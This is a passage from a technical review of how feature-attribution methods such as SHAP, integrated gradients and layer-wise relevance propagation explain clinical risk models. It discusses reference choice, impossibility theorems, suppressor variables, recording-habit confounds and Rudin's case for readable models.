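Each form has a well-known drawback. The observational form gives credit to characteristics that the model never reads. The interventional form runs the model on patients who don't exist, such as one with B but not A. A model that reads only B and a model that adds 10 points for each marker would both match our model's prediction, 10% or 30%, for every real patient. The observational form gives each marker 5 points in all three models. The interventional form gives A 10 points in our model, 0 in the model that reads only B, and 5 in the model that adds points for each marker, so its results depend on differences between the models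 that never affect a real patient's prediction.

Some critics regard having two forms as a fundamental problem for Shapley explanations. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the right form depends on the purpose. In one test, they used a model that predicted which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's characteristics by contribution under each form, then replaced up to ten of them with the average value, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking, because the other ranking can credit characteristics that the model doesn't read, and changing those has no effect.

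The observational form did better when the aim was to learn about biology. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a model that tends to pick one gene from a group that varies together and ignore the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. Training a different model that spreads its weights over related genes also helped. This took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours.

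A third test shows that, with the observational form, every contribution depends on which characteristics someone chose to include in the explanation. Using survey data on 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received credit although the model did not use it, and the other contributions shrank.

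Chen and colleagues recommend the interventional form for most explanations of a model, and it seems the better choice for a patient who asks why a system gave its advice. But the observational form can reveal that one variable is standing in for another. If a hospital has deliberately kept B out of the model, perhaps because B is a patient's ethnicity, the 5 points this form gives B are a warning that A may carry the same information.

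*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when several models predict equally well, no ranking of strongly correlated characteristics can be faithful to the model, stable across these models, and complete. A faithful ranking puts A first for the model that uses A and B first for the model that uses B. A ranking that stays the same for both models has to leave A and B tied, and is therefore incomplete. The paper proposes averaging the contributions over many models, which here gives A and B 5 points each. These averages no longer describe the one model that produced the advice, although they would be exact if the hospital acted on the models' average prediction.

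### Choosing the reference patient

The choice of reference patient can change whether a factor appears to raise or lower risk, as well as where it ranks in a list. Suppose a model's predicted risk falls by 2 percentage points for every extra gram of haemoglobin per decilitre of blood. A patient with cancer has 11 grams. Compared with a healthy person who has 14, her haemoglobin raises her predicted risk by 6 points. Compared with the average patient at the cancer clinic, who has 10, it lowers her predicted risk by 2 points. Both explanations are correct for the reference patient they use.

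*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that a neutral reference patient may not exist. Setting every characteristic to zero isn't neutral, because the result depends on how the software codes the data. Suppose men have 4 points more risk than women. If the software records women as 0 and men as 1, the reference patient is a woman, and a man's sex contributes 4 points. If the codes are swapped, the reference patient is a man, and a man's sex contributes nothing. Zero is also impossible for some characteristics, such as a living patient's height or blood pressure. Averages don't depend on the coding, but someone still has to decide whose average to use. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) likewise finds that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change an explanation.

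*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) shows that most contributions nearly vanish when the reference group centres on the person whose prediction we are explaining. Comparing a patient with others who closely resemble them, which might seem fairest, therefore leaves mainly the contributions of strongly curved effects. If the model is a weighted sum, the prediction for a patient who matches the reference average equals the group's average prediction, so there is no difference to explain.

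Defenders of contribution methods answer that every explanation compares one thing with another, so the reference should be chosen explicitly. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proposes clustering the training patients and using a suitable cluster as the comparison group. In the invented chemotherapy case, we could compare the patient only with other stage III patients over 65. Stage and age would then contribute nothing. If 20% of that group have raised CRP, her CRP would contribute 0.56 on the log-odds scale, which is the whole difference from the group's average. This is a good explanation of why her advice differs from that of other patients with the same stage and age.

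I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but it moves the difficulty to the choice of group.

Someone has to decide which of the hundreds of characteristics on file make two patients similar, and each characteristic's calculated contribution to the recommendation will depend on that decision.

### Impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) prove that, under precise conditions, some of the most popular feature attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

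| | Covered by the theorems | Outside them |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Methods whose contributions sum to the difference from the reference and add up when models add up, such as interventional SHAP and integrated gradients | Observational SHAP; LIME, whose contributions need not have the right sum |
| Models | Flexible classes, such as neural networks | Weighted sums |
| Inputs | Continuous values, such as laboratory results | Yes-or-no entries |
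| Questions | Whether a change in a characteristic would raise or lower the prediction; whether the model relies on a spurious characteristic; what change would produce a different result | How far the prediction is from the reference prediction |

Consider two models that predict risk from CRP alone, for a patient with a CRP of 45 mg/L and a reference patient with 5. In the first model, risk rises by half a percentage point per mg/L, from 10% at the reference to 30% at the patient's value. In the second, it rises from 10% to 35% at a CRP of 35, then falls by half a point per mg/L, so it is also 30% at 45. SHAP and integrated gradients attribute 20 points to CRP in both models. But if the patient's CRP drops to 43, the first model's prediction falls to 29% and the second's rises to 31%. Someone who sees only the 20 points therefore cannot tell whether a small drop in CRP would raise or lower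 the predicted risk.

Flexible model classes contain pairs of models that give the same contributions for a patient but respond differently when the patient's data change, so no general rule can infer a model's behaviour from the contributions. A weighted sum doesn't have this problem, because dividing a feature's contribution by the patient's difference from the reference value gives the feature's weight, which shows how any change in that feature would affect the output.

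The theorems establish what can happen, but not how often trained clinical models behave like the second one. A hospital can rule that case out by building its model so that risk can only rise with CRP. Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest getting round the problem by choosing a specific question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. The CRP question needs only one extra prediction, with CRP set to 43. Moving each of 350 characteristics up and down takes 700 predictions, which require little computation. Testing combinations soon requires a lot, since 350 characteristics form 61,075 pairs.

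Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual conditions tend to produce similar contributions. If SHAP and integrated gradients agree, the reason may only be that they share these conditions.

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves a broader theorem, that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance by the AI, an explanation that people can understand, and complete faithfulness of that explanation. The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Roughly, good performance in a complex environment takes a long program, and a short explanation cannot reproduce everything a long program does. The paper concludes that in most applications we should give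 up complete faithfulness. But the theorem does not show how close to faithful a short explanation can come, and an explanation of one patient's prediction has much less to reproduce than an account of the whole model.

### Credit for characteristics that could not have mattered

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) makes a different criticism, based on logic. It uses a small example, to which we add medical labels here. A program checks a patient's kidneys. If they are normal, it recommends a drug when a gene test is positive. If they are impaired, it ignores the gene test and recommends the drug when a blood test is positive. All eight combinations of kidney status and test results are equally likely, so the program recommends the drug to half of all patients.

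Both patients have normal kidneys and a positive blood test. The program doesn't recommend the drug for the first, whose gene test is negative, but does for the second, whose gene test is positive.

| Characteristic | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Normal kidneys | −25 | 0 |
| Gene test | −37.5 | +37.5 |
| Positive blood test | +12.5 | +12.5 |
| Sum | −50 | +50 |

Huang and Marques-Silva look for the smallest groups of characteristics that guarantee the output, whatever the patient's other values are. They call a characteristic relevant if it belongs to at least one such group. For the first patient, the only group is normal kidneys and the negative gene test, so the blood test is irrelevant, yet it receives 12.5 points. For the second patient, normal kidneys and the positive gene test form one group, and the two positive tests form another, so her kidneys are relevant,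 yet they receive no points.

These are exact Shapley values, so better estimation would not change them. The blood test gets credit because the calculation averages over patients with impaired kidneys, for whom the test alone determines the recommendation. If we allow only reference patients with normal kidneys, the test's contribution drops to zero.

Later papers extended the criticism. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant characteristic has the largest contribution. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant characteristics can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. Both the small example and the original search assume that inputs are yes-or-no and that every combination is equally likely, which is far from true of patient records. The proofs establish that the problem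 exists, but not how often it occurs in clinical models.

A defender of Shapley values can object that relevance and contribution measure different things. On this view, a positive blood test does raise the chance of a recommendation, averaged over all patients, and 12.5 points correctly measures that effect. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that early advocates promised more than this, since they said contributions would reflect any effect a characteristic has on the output. The objection does show that the mathematics is sound. But a doctor who reads that the blood test counted in favour of the drug will probably think that the program used the test result for this patient, when it did not.

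The critics have since narrowed their claim. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) blame the average prediction that SHAP assigns to each group of known characteristics, no longer Shapley values as such, and propose replacing that average. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses a replacement inspired by the analysis of voting power. A group scores 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't, and the Shapley rule then divides a total of 1 among the characteristics. For the first patient, the kidneys and the gene test receive a half each and the blood test receives nothing. For the second, the gene test receives two thirds and the other two receive a sixth each.

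The corrected scores fit this program well, but they are less helpful when many small effects add up. In one version of the chemotherapy case, seventy minor characteristics replace CRP. Stage, age and any 32 of the seventy are enough to guarantee the advice, so all 72 characteristics are relevant, and there are about 9 × 10¹⁹ smallest groups. Stage and age belong to every group, so they receive equal scores, although stage adds 0.8 to the log-odds and age only 0.5. The scores show what secured the advice but lose information about the size of the risk. They can also be hard to compute, although Létoffé and colleagues identify types of model for which the calculation is manageable and suggest a change to the SHAP software that removes some of the faults and adds little computation.

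### Contribution and cause

Even a contribution that describes the model perfectly may be misleading about the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Because blood pressure normally rises with age, a good model uses age to judge whether a reading is high.

As an invented example, suppose normal blood pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and the model's risk score is the amount by which a reading exceeds normal. The reference patient is 60 and has a blood pressure of 130, which is normal for that age.

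| Patient | Normal for age | Score | Contribution of blood pressure | Contribution of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 80, blood pressure 150 | 140 | 10 | +20 | −10 |
| Age 40, blood pressure 130 | 120 | 10 | 0 | +10 |

Age has no connection with the disease, but the explanation for the younger patient attributes all her excess risk to being 40, and the older patient's age appears to protect her. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor, because the model uses it to remove irrelevant variation from another input.

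Haufe and colleagues report that Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and counterfactual explanations can all give importance to suppressors. A common check on explanations, which removes an important characteristic and looks for a drop in accuracy, doesn't reveal the problem. Removing age from this model would make it less accurate, which would confirm that age is important. Using a model whose weights anyone can read doesn't help either, because the weight of −0.5 on age would be just as easy to misunderstand.

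The contributions correctly show that the model depends on the patient's age, but they can't show why. An alternative, the Pattern method, measures how the model's output varies with each characteristic separately. In our example the score is unrelated to age, so age receives zero. Haufe and colleagues describe newer versions for models with curved effects. The Pattern result alone would not mislead a doctor about the disease, but it also wouldn't show her that a wrong date of birth could change the prediction.

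The consequences are most serious when someone uses contributions to choose a treatment. In intensive care, for instance, researchers have used explanations of a mortality model to look for drugs or other interventions that might save patients. Haufe and colleagues object that such a model may rely on symptoms or suppressors. Treating a symptom can change the prediction without affecting the condition that causes the symptom. To know which changes would help the patient, we need to know how the characteristics affect one another and the outcome. Records of past patients generally can't establish this by themselves.

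A system that compares treatments also needs causal assumptions, but only about the treatment's effects. In the earlier relapse example, one marker adds 10 points to the drug's benefit. If the estimates are correct, that is a good reason to prescribe the drug. But giving a patient the marker, if that were possible, might not make the drug work better for her, because the marker may only accompany whatever makes the tumour sensitive to the drug.

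## Studies of models that use hundreds of patient characteristics or more

Suppose that forty minor characteristics replace CRP in the chemotherapy model, each adding 0.02 to the log-odds. A patient has stage III disease, is over 65 and has all forty. Her stage and age alone give her a risk of 15.4%, below the 20% threshold at which the hospital advises chemotherapy. The forty minor characteristics together add 0.8 to the log-odds, which raises her risk to 28.9%.

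Her doctor sees a list of the five largest contributions. It contains stage, age and three of the forty minor characteristics, picked arbitrarily because all forty contribute equally. The five entries add up to a risk of only 16.2%, which is below the threshold, so a doctor who took the list for the whole explanation would expect the opposite advice. The list would need stage, age and at least sixteen of the minor characteristics to pass the threshold.

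In real models the contributions are unequal, and how much a short list leaves out depends on how unequal they are.

### How the Essen network spreads its contributions

Keyl and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to calculate how much each of 350 characteristics contributed to the predicted survival of individual patients across 38 kinds of cancer. Across all patients, 114 characteristics account for 90% of the contributions, counting both those that raise the risk and those that lower it. The other 236 matter little on average, but 114 is far more than a doctor can go through with a patient. The list also has no obvious cutoff, since the fifth most important characteristic counts 77% as much as the first. The top five are CRP, free T3 (a thyroid hormone), the general fitness score, metastatic status and LDH (an enzyme that damaged tissue releases).

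An average over all patients can also miss a factor that matters greatly for a few. Among patients who had received a ureteral stent, a tube that keeps urine flowing from the kidney, the stent raised the predicted risk by an average of 0.074 on the network's own scale, compared with an average of 0.071 for CRP, which ranks first overall. But few patients have a stent, so its average importance across all patients is close to zero. Keyl and colleagues therefore report diagnoses separately, as averages over the patients who have them.

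To find interactions, they took pairs of characteristics and compared patients in the top and bottom tenth for one of the two. They counted a pair as interacting if the values of the other characteristic contributed differently in the two groups. Of 8,294 pairs, 1,373 (17%) interacted. A high CRP, for example, counted for more when platelets were low, which fits the patient mentioned earlier who had many platelets and whose raised CRP did not count against them. CRP interacted less than half as strongly with blood urea nitrogen, and not at all with the liver enzyme AST.

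The count of 1,373 interactions is hard to interpret. The full number may be much larger, because the test excluded all diagnoses, procedures, drugs and types of cancer, which make up 226 of the 350 inputs. But a very small interaction can be statistically significant in a dataset this large, and many of the 1,373 may make little difference to any one patient.

Even some parts of the cancer's stage were hard to interpret. The correlation between a patient's score and its contribution was 0.92 for metastatic status and 0.76 for spread to the lymph nodes, so a doctor could roughly guess these contributions from the scores. The correlation was only 0.07 for T stage, which describes the size and extent of the original tumour, and 0.02 for tumour grade, which describes how abnormal the cells look. Keyl and colleagues conclude that T stage and grade need to be read in the context of other characteristics.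 The low correlations could also mean that the network made little use of them.

Keyl and colleagues propose a "clinician's guide", a chart showing how one patient's characteristics contribute to the prediction. In one example, impaired breathing, pain, age and advanced disease raise the patient's predicted risk, while high lymphocyte and platelet counts lower it. The chart also gives the median survival of 100 patients with a similar predicted risk. Keyl and colleagues urge particular caution in interpreting the contributions of cancer drugs. Doctors chose the drugs to suit the patients, so a favourable contribution may reflect the kind of patient who receives a drug rather than the drug's effect.

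It is less clear how many characteristics a good prediction needs. The network had a concordance index of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for a conventional survival model with ten automatically selected characteristics. Stage had an index of 0.56 in a somewhat different set of patients. Ten characteristics therefore seem to provide most of the improvement over stage. The other 340 may not account for all of the remaining gap, because the network can also use interactions between characteristics, while the smaller model only adds up its inputs.

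The external check covered 3,288 patients with advanced lung cancer from about 280 American cancer clinics, and only 18 characteristics. The average effects of these characteristics closely matched those in Essen, with a correlation of 0.9, but the interactions matched less well, with a correlation of 0.59. This is good evidence for those characteristics in lung cancer, but the study did not check the other 332 characteristics or the other 37 kinds of cancer outside Essen.

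### Contributions for each event in a record

The Essen network receives one value for each characteristic. Newer models often process a record as a sequence of dated events, in which the same drug or test can appear many times.

*Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, 2026) describes BERT-LER, a transformer, which is the type of neural network used in language models. It was first trained on about half of a database of 75 million patients, and its vocabulary contains more than 153,000 codes for diagnoses, drugs, tests, procedures and personal details. Its input for each patient is at most 512 of these codes, spanning up to five years. One version predicts whether a patient whose asthma is under control will lose control of it.

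Integrated gradients assigns a contribution to every event in the patient's record. Du and colleagues chose this method over SHAP because it needs no extra steps as the record gets longer. It measures these contributions against a reference in which zeros replace the patient's events inside the model. No patient has such a record, so a doctor can't read the contributions as a comparison with any particular patient.

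The highest-ranked events make medical sense. They include codes for asthma severity, reliever inhalers, chronic obstructive lung disease and obesity. I don't think this is much evidence that the explanations are faithful, because a list of well-known risk factors would look equally sensible if the model had relied on something else. The ranking also favours common events, because Du and colleagues reduce the scores of rare codes and leave any with fewer than 30 occurrences out of their list of top predictors. That is reasonable for a summary of the model, but a rare event could be the main reason for one patient's prediction.

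*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model of a person's diagnoses over a lifetime. The researchers trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Its inputs are the age at which each diagnosis first appeared, sex, body mass index, smoking and alcohol consumption. It predicts the future rates of more than 1,000 diseases.

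Shmatko and colleagues used SHAP to explain the predictions for one person who developed pancreatic cancer at 68. Earlier digestive diseases had raised the predicted rate of pancreatic cancer 19-fold just before that diagnosis. The cancer diagnosis then raised the predicted death rate almost 10,000-fold. These contributions multiply a rate, so several moderate ones can produce a very large effect. For example, five diagnoses that each multiply the rate by 1.8 would together raise it about 19-fold.

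In Delphi-2M, the contribution of a diagnosis also depends on how long ago it was made. Septicaemia, a severe infection of the blood, raises predicted mortality sharply, but the effect soon falls to nearly nothing. The effect of a cancer fades more slowly, with a half-life of several years. An explanation that lists "septicaemia" without a date therefore leaves out much of why it affected the prediction.

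When an earlier diagnosis of one disease raised the predicted rate of another, an earlier diagnosis of the second often raised the predicted rate of the first by about as much. We'd expect this from a model that has learned which diseases occur together but not which causes which. Shmatko and colleagues warn against treating the relationships as causal.

### Explanations from simulated futures

The Epic models that Waxler and colleagues introduced estimate a risk from simulated continuations of a patient's record. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger successor that also covers children and recorded deaths. The model reads events as small units called tokens. It can handle 16,384 tokens at once, and the average record in its data has about 1,685. It predicts death within 30 days of hospital admission well, with an AUC of 0.94. This means that it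 has a 94% chance of assigning a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died in that period than to one who did not. The main text reports accuracy and calibration, but not how much individual events contributed to a prediction.

Small contributions would be very hard to measure in such a model. Nagarathnam and colleagues mostly use 60 simulations per patient to predict deaths and diseases. Suppose the model's risk for our patient with forty minor characteristics is the share of an unlimited number of simulations that would contain a relapse, and that this share is 28.9%. An estimate from 60 simulations is typically off by about 6 percentage points. Roughly one time in twelve, it would be 20% or lower and reverse the advice, even though her record had not changed.

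Removing one of the forty characteristics lowers her risk by only 0.4 points. To distinguish that from chance, we would need around 100,000 independent simulations with the characteristic and another 100,000 without it.

Simulation does allow other kinds of explanation. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data*, a 2026 paper on a similar model, points out that clinicians can read the simulated course of a patient who dies and judge the likely causes. They might find that kidney failure usually follows an infection in these simulations. That would tell them how the model predicts the patient will die, but not which facts in the existing record led to the prediction.

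Nagarathnam and colleagues discard simulations that are still unfinished after several attempts. These tend to cover a long period or contain many events, so the remaining simulations may give too simple a picture of the sickest patients.

Another option is to change the record and run the simulation again. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) does this for patients hospitalized with COVID-19 and examines how their simulated outcomes over seven days change. This comes closer to explaining why a patient has a high predicted risk, at least for changes large enough to stand out from the random variation. It doesn't show what would happen if a doctor changed the treatment. Nagarathnam and colleagues make the same point about their own model, which learned from past records what followed treatment changes that doctors had reasons for making.

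### Contributions for each data source

Some systems first divide the prediction among a few sources of data. In *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025) predict whether intensive care patients will die in hospital, using data from their first 48 hours. One neural network reads hourly measurements such as blood pressure, oxygen saturation and level of consciousness, which total 3,648 numbers per patient. A second network reads the clinical notes. The system combines the two risk estimates in a weighted sum on the log-odds scale.

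Because the last step is a weighted sum, each source's contribution can be calculated exactly, without a separate estimation method. The median share was about 37% for the notes and about 63% for the measurements. The shares varied widely between patients, but one source rarely accounted for more than 80%.

The system also reports whether the two sources agree. The following results are for 2,448 test patients.

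| Risk according to the two sources | Share of patients | Died in hospital | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 78.8% | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| One high, one low | 16.1% | 27.9% | 31.1% |
| Both high | 5.1% | 66.9% | 67.4% |

An explanation seems most useful for patients whose notes and measurements give very different estimates of risk. More than a quarter of these patients died, and the combined risk of around 31% doesn't show the difference between the two estimates. In 360 of the 394 cases, the estimate was high from the notes and low from the measurements. A doctor who knows this can go straight to the notes and check what they contain.

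The percentage shares alone would not show such a conflict, because Bakumenko and colleagues calculate them without regard to direction. If the measurements lower the log-odds by 0.6 and the notes raise them by 0.4, the shares are 60% and 40%, the same as if both sources raised the log-odds by those amounts.

Bakumenko and colleagues use integrated gradients to explain the result within each source. These can identify, for example, a long period of low blood pressure or a phrase in the notes. Unlike the split between sources, which is exact, they are estimates of how a neural network used its inputs.

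### Recording habits as hidden signals

A health record reflects what staff did and chose to write down as well as how ill the patient was. *Medical world models* (2026), a paper on models of patients' health over time, warns that the future these models learn to predict from records is "not purely biological". A model can predict accurately from recording habits, and the explanation will then attribute their effect to a disease or a test.

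The favourable contribution of gastritis in the Essen network is probably an example. Keyl and colleagues suggest that a note of gastritis implies nothing more urgent was wrong. Heart failure and duodenitis, an inflammation of the upper intestine, also contributed favourably. The explanation for gastritis seems to fit heart failure less well, because heart failure is often serious. A doctor would need to look into heart failure's contribution before accepting or dismissing it.

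Shmatko and colleagues measured how the source of the data affected Delphi-2M's predictions. UK Biobank combines hospital records, family doctors' records, disease registries and participants' own reports, but not every source is available for every person. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the predicted rates were on average ten times higher in people who already had another hospital record. For septicaemia, which comes from hospital data in 93% of cases, the predicted rates were eight times higher.

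Part of this difference is probably real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. But part of it seems to come from how the study assembled its data. If a person's only hospital record is for a broken wrist, the explanation could show the wrist as a reason for a higher risk of septicaemia, even though the estimate rose because the study had access to the person's hospital file.

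Laboratory tests raise a similar problem. Doctors order some tests mainly for patients who are already in hospital, so the fact that a test was done can be informative whatever the result. Du and colleagues tested this by training a version of BERT-LER on which tests each patient had taken, without the results.

| Outcome to predict | AUC without test results | AUC with test results |
|---|---|---|
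| Loss of asthma control | 0.676 | 0.682 |
| Asthma exacerbation | 0.706 | 0.724 |
| Abnormal anaemia test | 0.787 | 0.910 |
| Low blood sodium | 0.698 | 0.867 |

Test results added almost nothing to predictions of loss of asthma control once the model had the rest of the record, including which tests the patient had taken. They helped much more in predicting later laboratory values, as we would expect. The contribution that BERT-LER assigns to a test combines the fact that someone ordered it with its result, so a doctor who sees that a kidney test raised the predicted risk can't tell whether the patient's kidneys had anything to do with it. The Epic model records taking a sample and receiving the result as separate events, which would at least make it possible to separate their contributions.

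Clinical notes can contain a doctor's own prediction. In the intensive care model, the phrase "poor prognosis" raises the predicted risk and a planned transfer to a less intensive ward lowers it. These are good predictors, but a doctor who treats the model as a second opinion may be reading a judgement that a colleague already wrote down.

In the Essen network, a missing test can affect the prediction without appearing in the explanation. If a laboratory value wasn't measured, the network receives two zeros in its place. It can learn to use this combination in its predictions, but layer-wise relevance propagation assigns no contribution to an input of zero, so any influence of the missing test is attributed elsewhere in the explanation.

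### How far different methods agree

Nobody knows the true contribution of each characteristic in a complex clinical model, so researchers often check an explanation method by comparing its results with something else. Keyl and colleagues compared the average effect of each characteristic in their network with its effect in a conventional survival model. The correlation was 0.93 for the characteristics that were also available in the American data and 0.85 for all characteristics. The two approaches therefore mostly agree on what is good or bad for patients in general. The correlation is much weaker evidence about individual patients, because the same test result can contribute differently in different patients.

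Agreement on individual patients appears to be weaker, judging by the heart patient in the study by Padmanabhan and colleagues and the six-method test that Sarpong and Commey cite. Some of this disagreement is harmless. Suppose two methods both estimate a contribution of about 0.02 for each of our patient's forty minor characteristics, with tiny random errors. Stage and age appear in both top-five lists, but the random errors determine which minor characteristics fill the other three places. In 79% of cases, the lists have only stage and age in common, even though the two methods' numbers are almost identical. Comparisons of methods on broad records should therefore cover the size and direction of the contributions as well as their ranks.

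Differences in the size of a contribution are harder to dismiss. SHAP gave the heart patient's type of chest pain a far larger contribution than LIME did. A doctor reading the SHAP explanation would consider the chest pain important, but would hardly notice it in the LIME explanation.

Du and colleagues compared BERT-LER's explanations with those from RETAIN, an older neural network designed to be easier to interpret. For loss of asthma control, the two models produced similar lists of top characteristics. For anaemia, many of BERT-LER's top characteristics had a clear link with the condition, but none of RETAIN's did. RETAIN also predicted anaemia less accurately, so the difference may come from what the two models learned rather than from the explanation methods.

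Testing explanations against the model itself avoids this difficulty. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this for models that use patient data over time. According to the paper, a method that works for one clinical prediction task may fail for another with different inputs and outcomes. A hospital therefore can't assume that an explanation method that performed well on someone else's model will be reliable for its own.

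### Grouping characteristics

Combining contributions is the simplest way to keep an explanation short without losing most of them. Suppose our patient's forty minor characteristics are twenty laboratory results, twelve earlier diagnoses and eight drugs.

| Group | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Stage III | 0.80 |
| Age over 65 | 0.50 |
| Laboratory results | 0.40 |
| Earlier diagnoses | 0.24 |
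| Drugs | 0.16 |

This list also has five entries, but together they account for the whole difference between the patient and the reference. The doctor can see that stage and age would not have been enough, and that the laboratory results alone counted almost as much as age.

Some grouping is necessary because of how records code events. Du and colleagues found the asthma drug albuterol under several codes, depending on how doctors prescribed it and pharmacies recorded it. They recommend interpreting the codes' contributions together, since a doctor wants to know how much the drug counted overall. In the Epic model, one prescription for low-dose aspirin can take up six tokens, three for the drug and three for details such as dose and frequency. One of the tokens is "06", the last part of the drug's code, and a contribution for "06" would mean nothing to a doctor.

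Groups can also combine measurements taken over time. *INTERVenE* (2026) describes a model that uses named clinical states and trends instead of raw values. On average across 300 patients, severe hypoalbuminaemia (a very low level of the blood protein albumin) contributed most to predictions of death, while a falling level of a liver enzyme lowered the predicted risk. A single contribution for a "falling" level is easier to understand than a separate one for each of ten blood tests, but someone had to decide in advance what counts as a fall and over how long.

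A group's total can also hide large effects that cancel out. If one laboratory result adds 0.6 to the log-odds and another subtracts 0.6, the total for laboratory results is zero. A doctor might conclude that they didn't matter, although an error in either one could change the advice. Showing the increases and decreases separately would solve this problem but require one more number per group.

The choice of groups also affects the ranking. CRP could belong with the other laboratory results, or with fever and a recent infection in a group called "inflammation". Both are medically sensible, but a larger group tends to have a larger total, so whoever defines the groups partly decides what looks most important.

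When characteristics interact, a group's total contribution can depend on whether the software forms the group before or after it calculates the contributions. Suppose a patient's risk rises by 18 points only if raised CRP, low platelets and old age are all present. The Shapley rule gives each of the three 6 points, so the two laboratory results total 12. If the software treats the laboratory results as a single characteristic from the start, they receive 9 points together and age receives the other 9, although neither the patient nor the model has changed. An explanation that uses groups therefore needs to state when the software formed them.

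Grouping also makes errors harder to find. The total of 0.40 for laboratory results doesn't show that one of the twenty results came from another patient's blood sample. Bakumenko and colleagues let doctors see which measurements and phrases counted most in each data source, which helps when a few of them stand out. But our patient's twenty results contribute equally, so this detail wouldn't show the doctor which one to check.

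## Comparisons with models whose weights can be read

A hospital could avoid many of these problems by using a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

### Rudin's argument

An explanation that reproduced everything the model computes could replace the model. Rudin concludes that any explanation short of that must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of patients, a doctor can't tell whether her patient is one of the other 10%. This objection applies most directly to methods such as LIME, which imitate the model. Exact Shapley values avoid it, but unlike a short formula, they don't show how the prediction would change if the patient's data changed.

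Long lists of inputs also make mistakes more likely. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. If each input has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 73% of forms will contain at least one error. The figure would be 97% for the 350 inputs of the Essen cancer network and 10% for a score with ten inputs. Hospital software copies many values automatically, so the real error rate may be lower, but a doctor could check every input only for the ten-input score.

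Rudin calls it a myth that simple models predict less well, at least for records of meaningful, named characteristics. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

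Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why accurate simple models should be common. Medical outcomes are noisy, meaning two patients with identical records can fare differently. With noisy data, many models predict about equally well, and a large and varied set of such models probably includes a simple one. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, describe a fast way to find almost all the near-optimal small decision trees for a dataset, so that experts can choose one that fits what they know. Rudin's argument is a reason to expect a good simple model, but confirming that one exists for a particular dataset requires comparing models on that data.

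Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy an unreadable model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which the organisation deploying the model has to prove that no such readable model exists, which would be very hard. Rudin also offers a milder alternative, in which developers report how accurate a readable model is on the same task. This seems easier to defend because it requires only some extra work.

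### Four kinds of readable model

A point score gives each characteristic a whole number of points and adds them up. The chemotherapy model with three characteristics becomes a point score if we multiply its weights by ten: 8 points for stage III, 7 for raised CRP and 5 for age over 65, with chemotherapy advised at 17 points or more. Doctors have developed hundreds of such scores, mostly by hand. Software can now choose the points by looking for the model that minimises

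share of training patients misclassified + λ × number of terms

If λ is 0.01, the software adds a characteristic only when it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

Sparse regression also adds up weighted characteristics, but the weights need not be whole numbers. Its most common form, the lasso, uses a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, which removes the corresponding characteristics from the model, though hundreds of others may remain.

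An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

In an ordinary weighted sum, every extra year of age adds the same amount. Rudin writes that she knows of no healthcare model where this is appropriate. If the model uses a curve for age instead, the risk can rise steeply between 60 and 75 and then level off, and a doctor can read from the graph how much the patient's age contributes. One model of this kind, the explainable boosting machine, also includes terms for selected pairs of characteristics. A single such term is enough to represent the interaction between CRP and platelets in the two-marker example.

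A rule list is a series of if-then statements. Rudin gives one with three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicts arrests about as well as COMPAS. The chemotherapy advice needs only one rule: if the patient has stage III disease, is over 65 and has raised CRP, advise chemotherapy, and otherwise don't. This rule reproduces the recommendation exactly but doesn't give the risk, so a patient who would prefer a different risk threshold can't apply one.

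### Asthma and pneumonia
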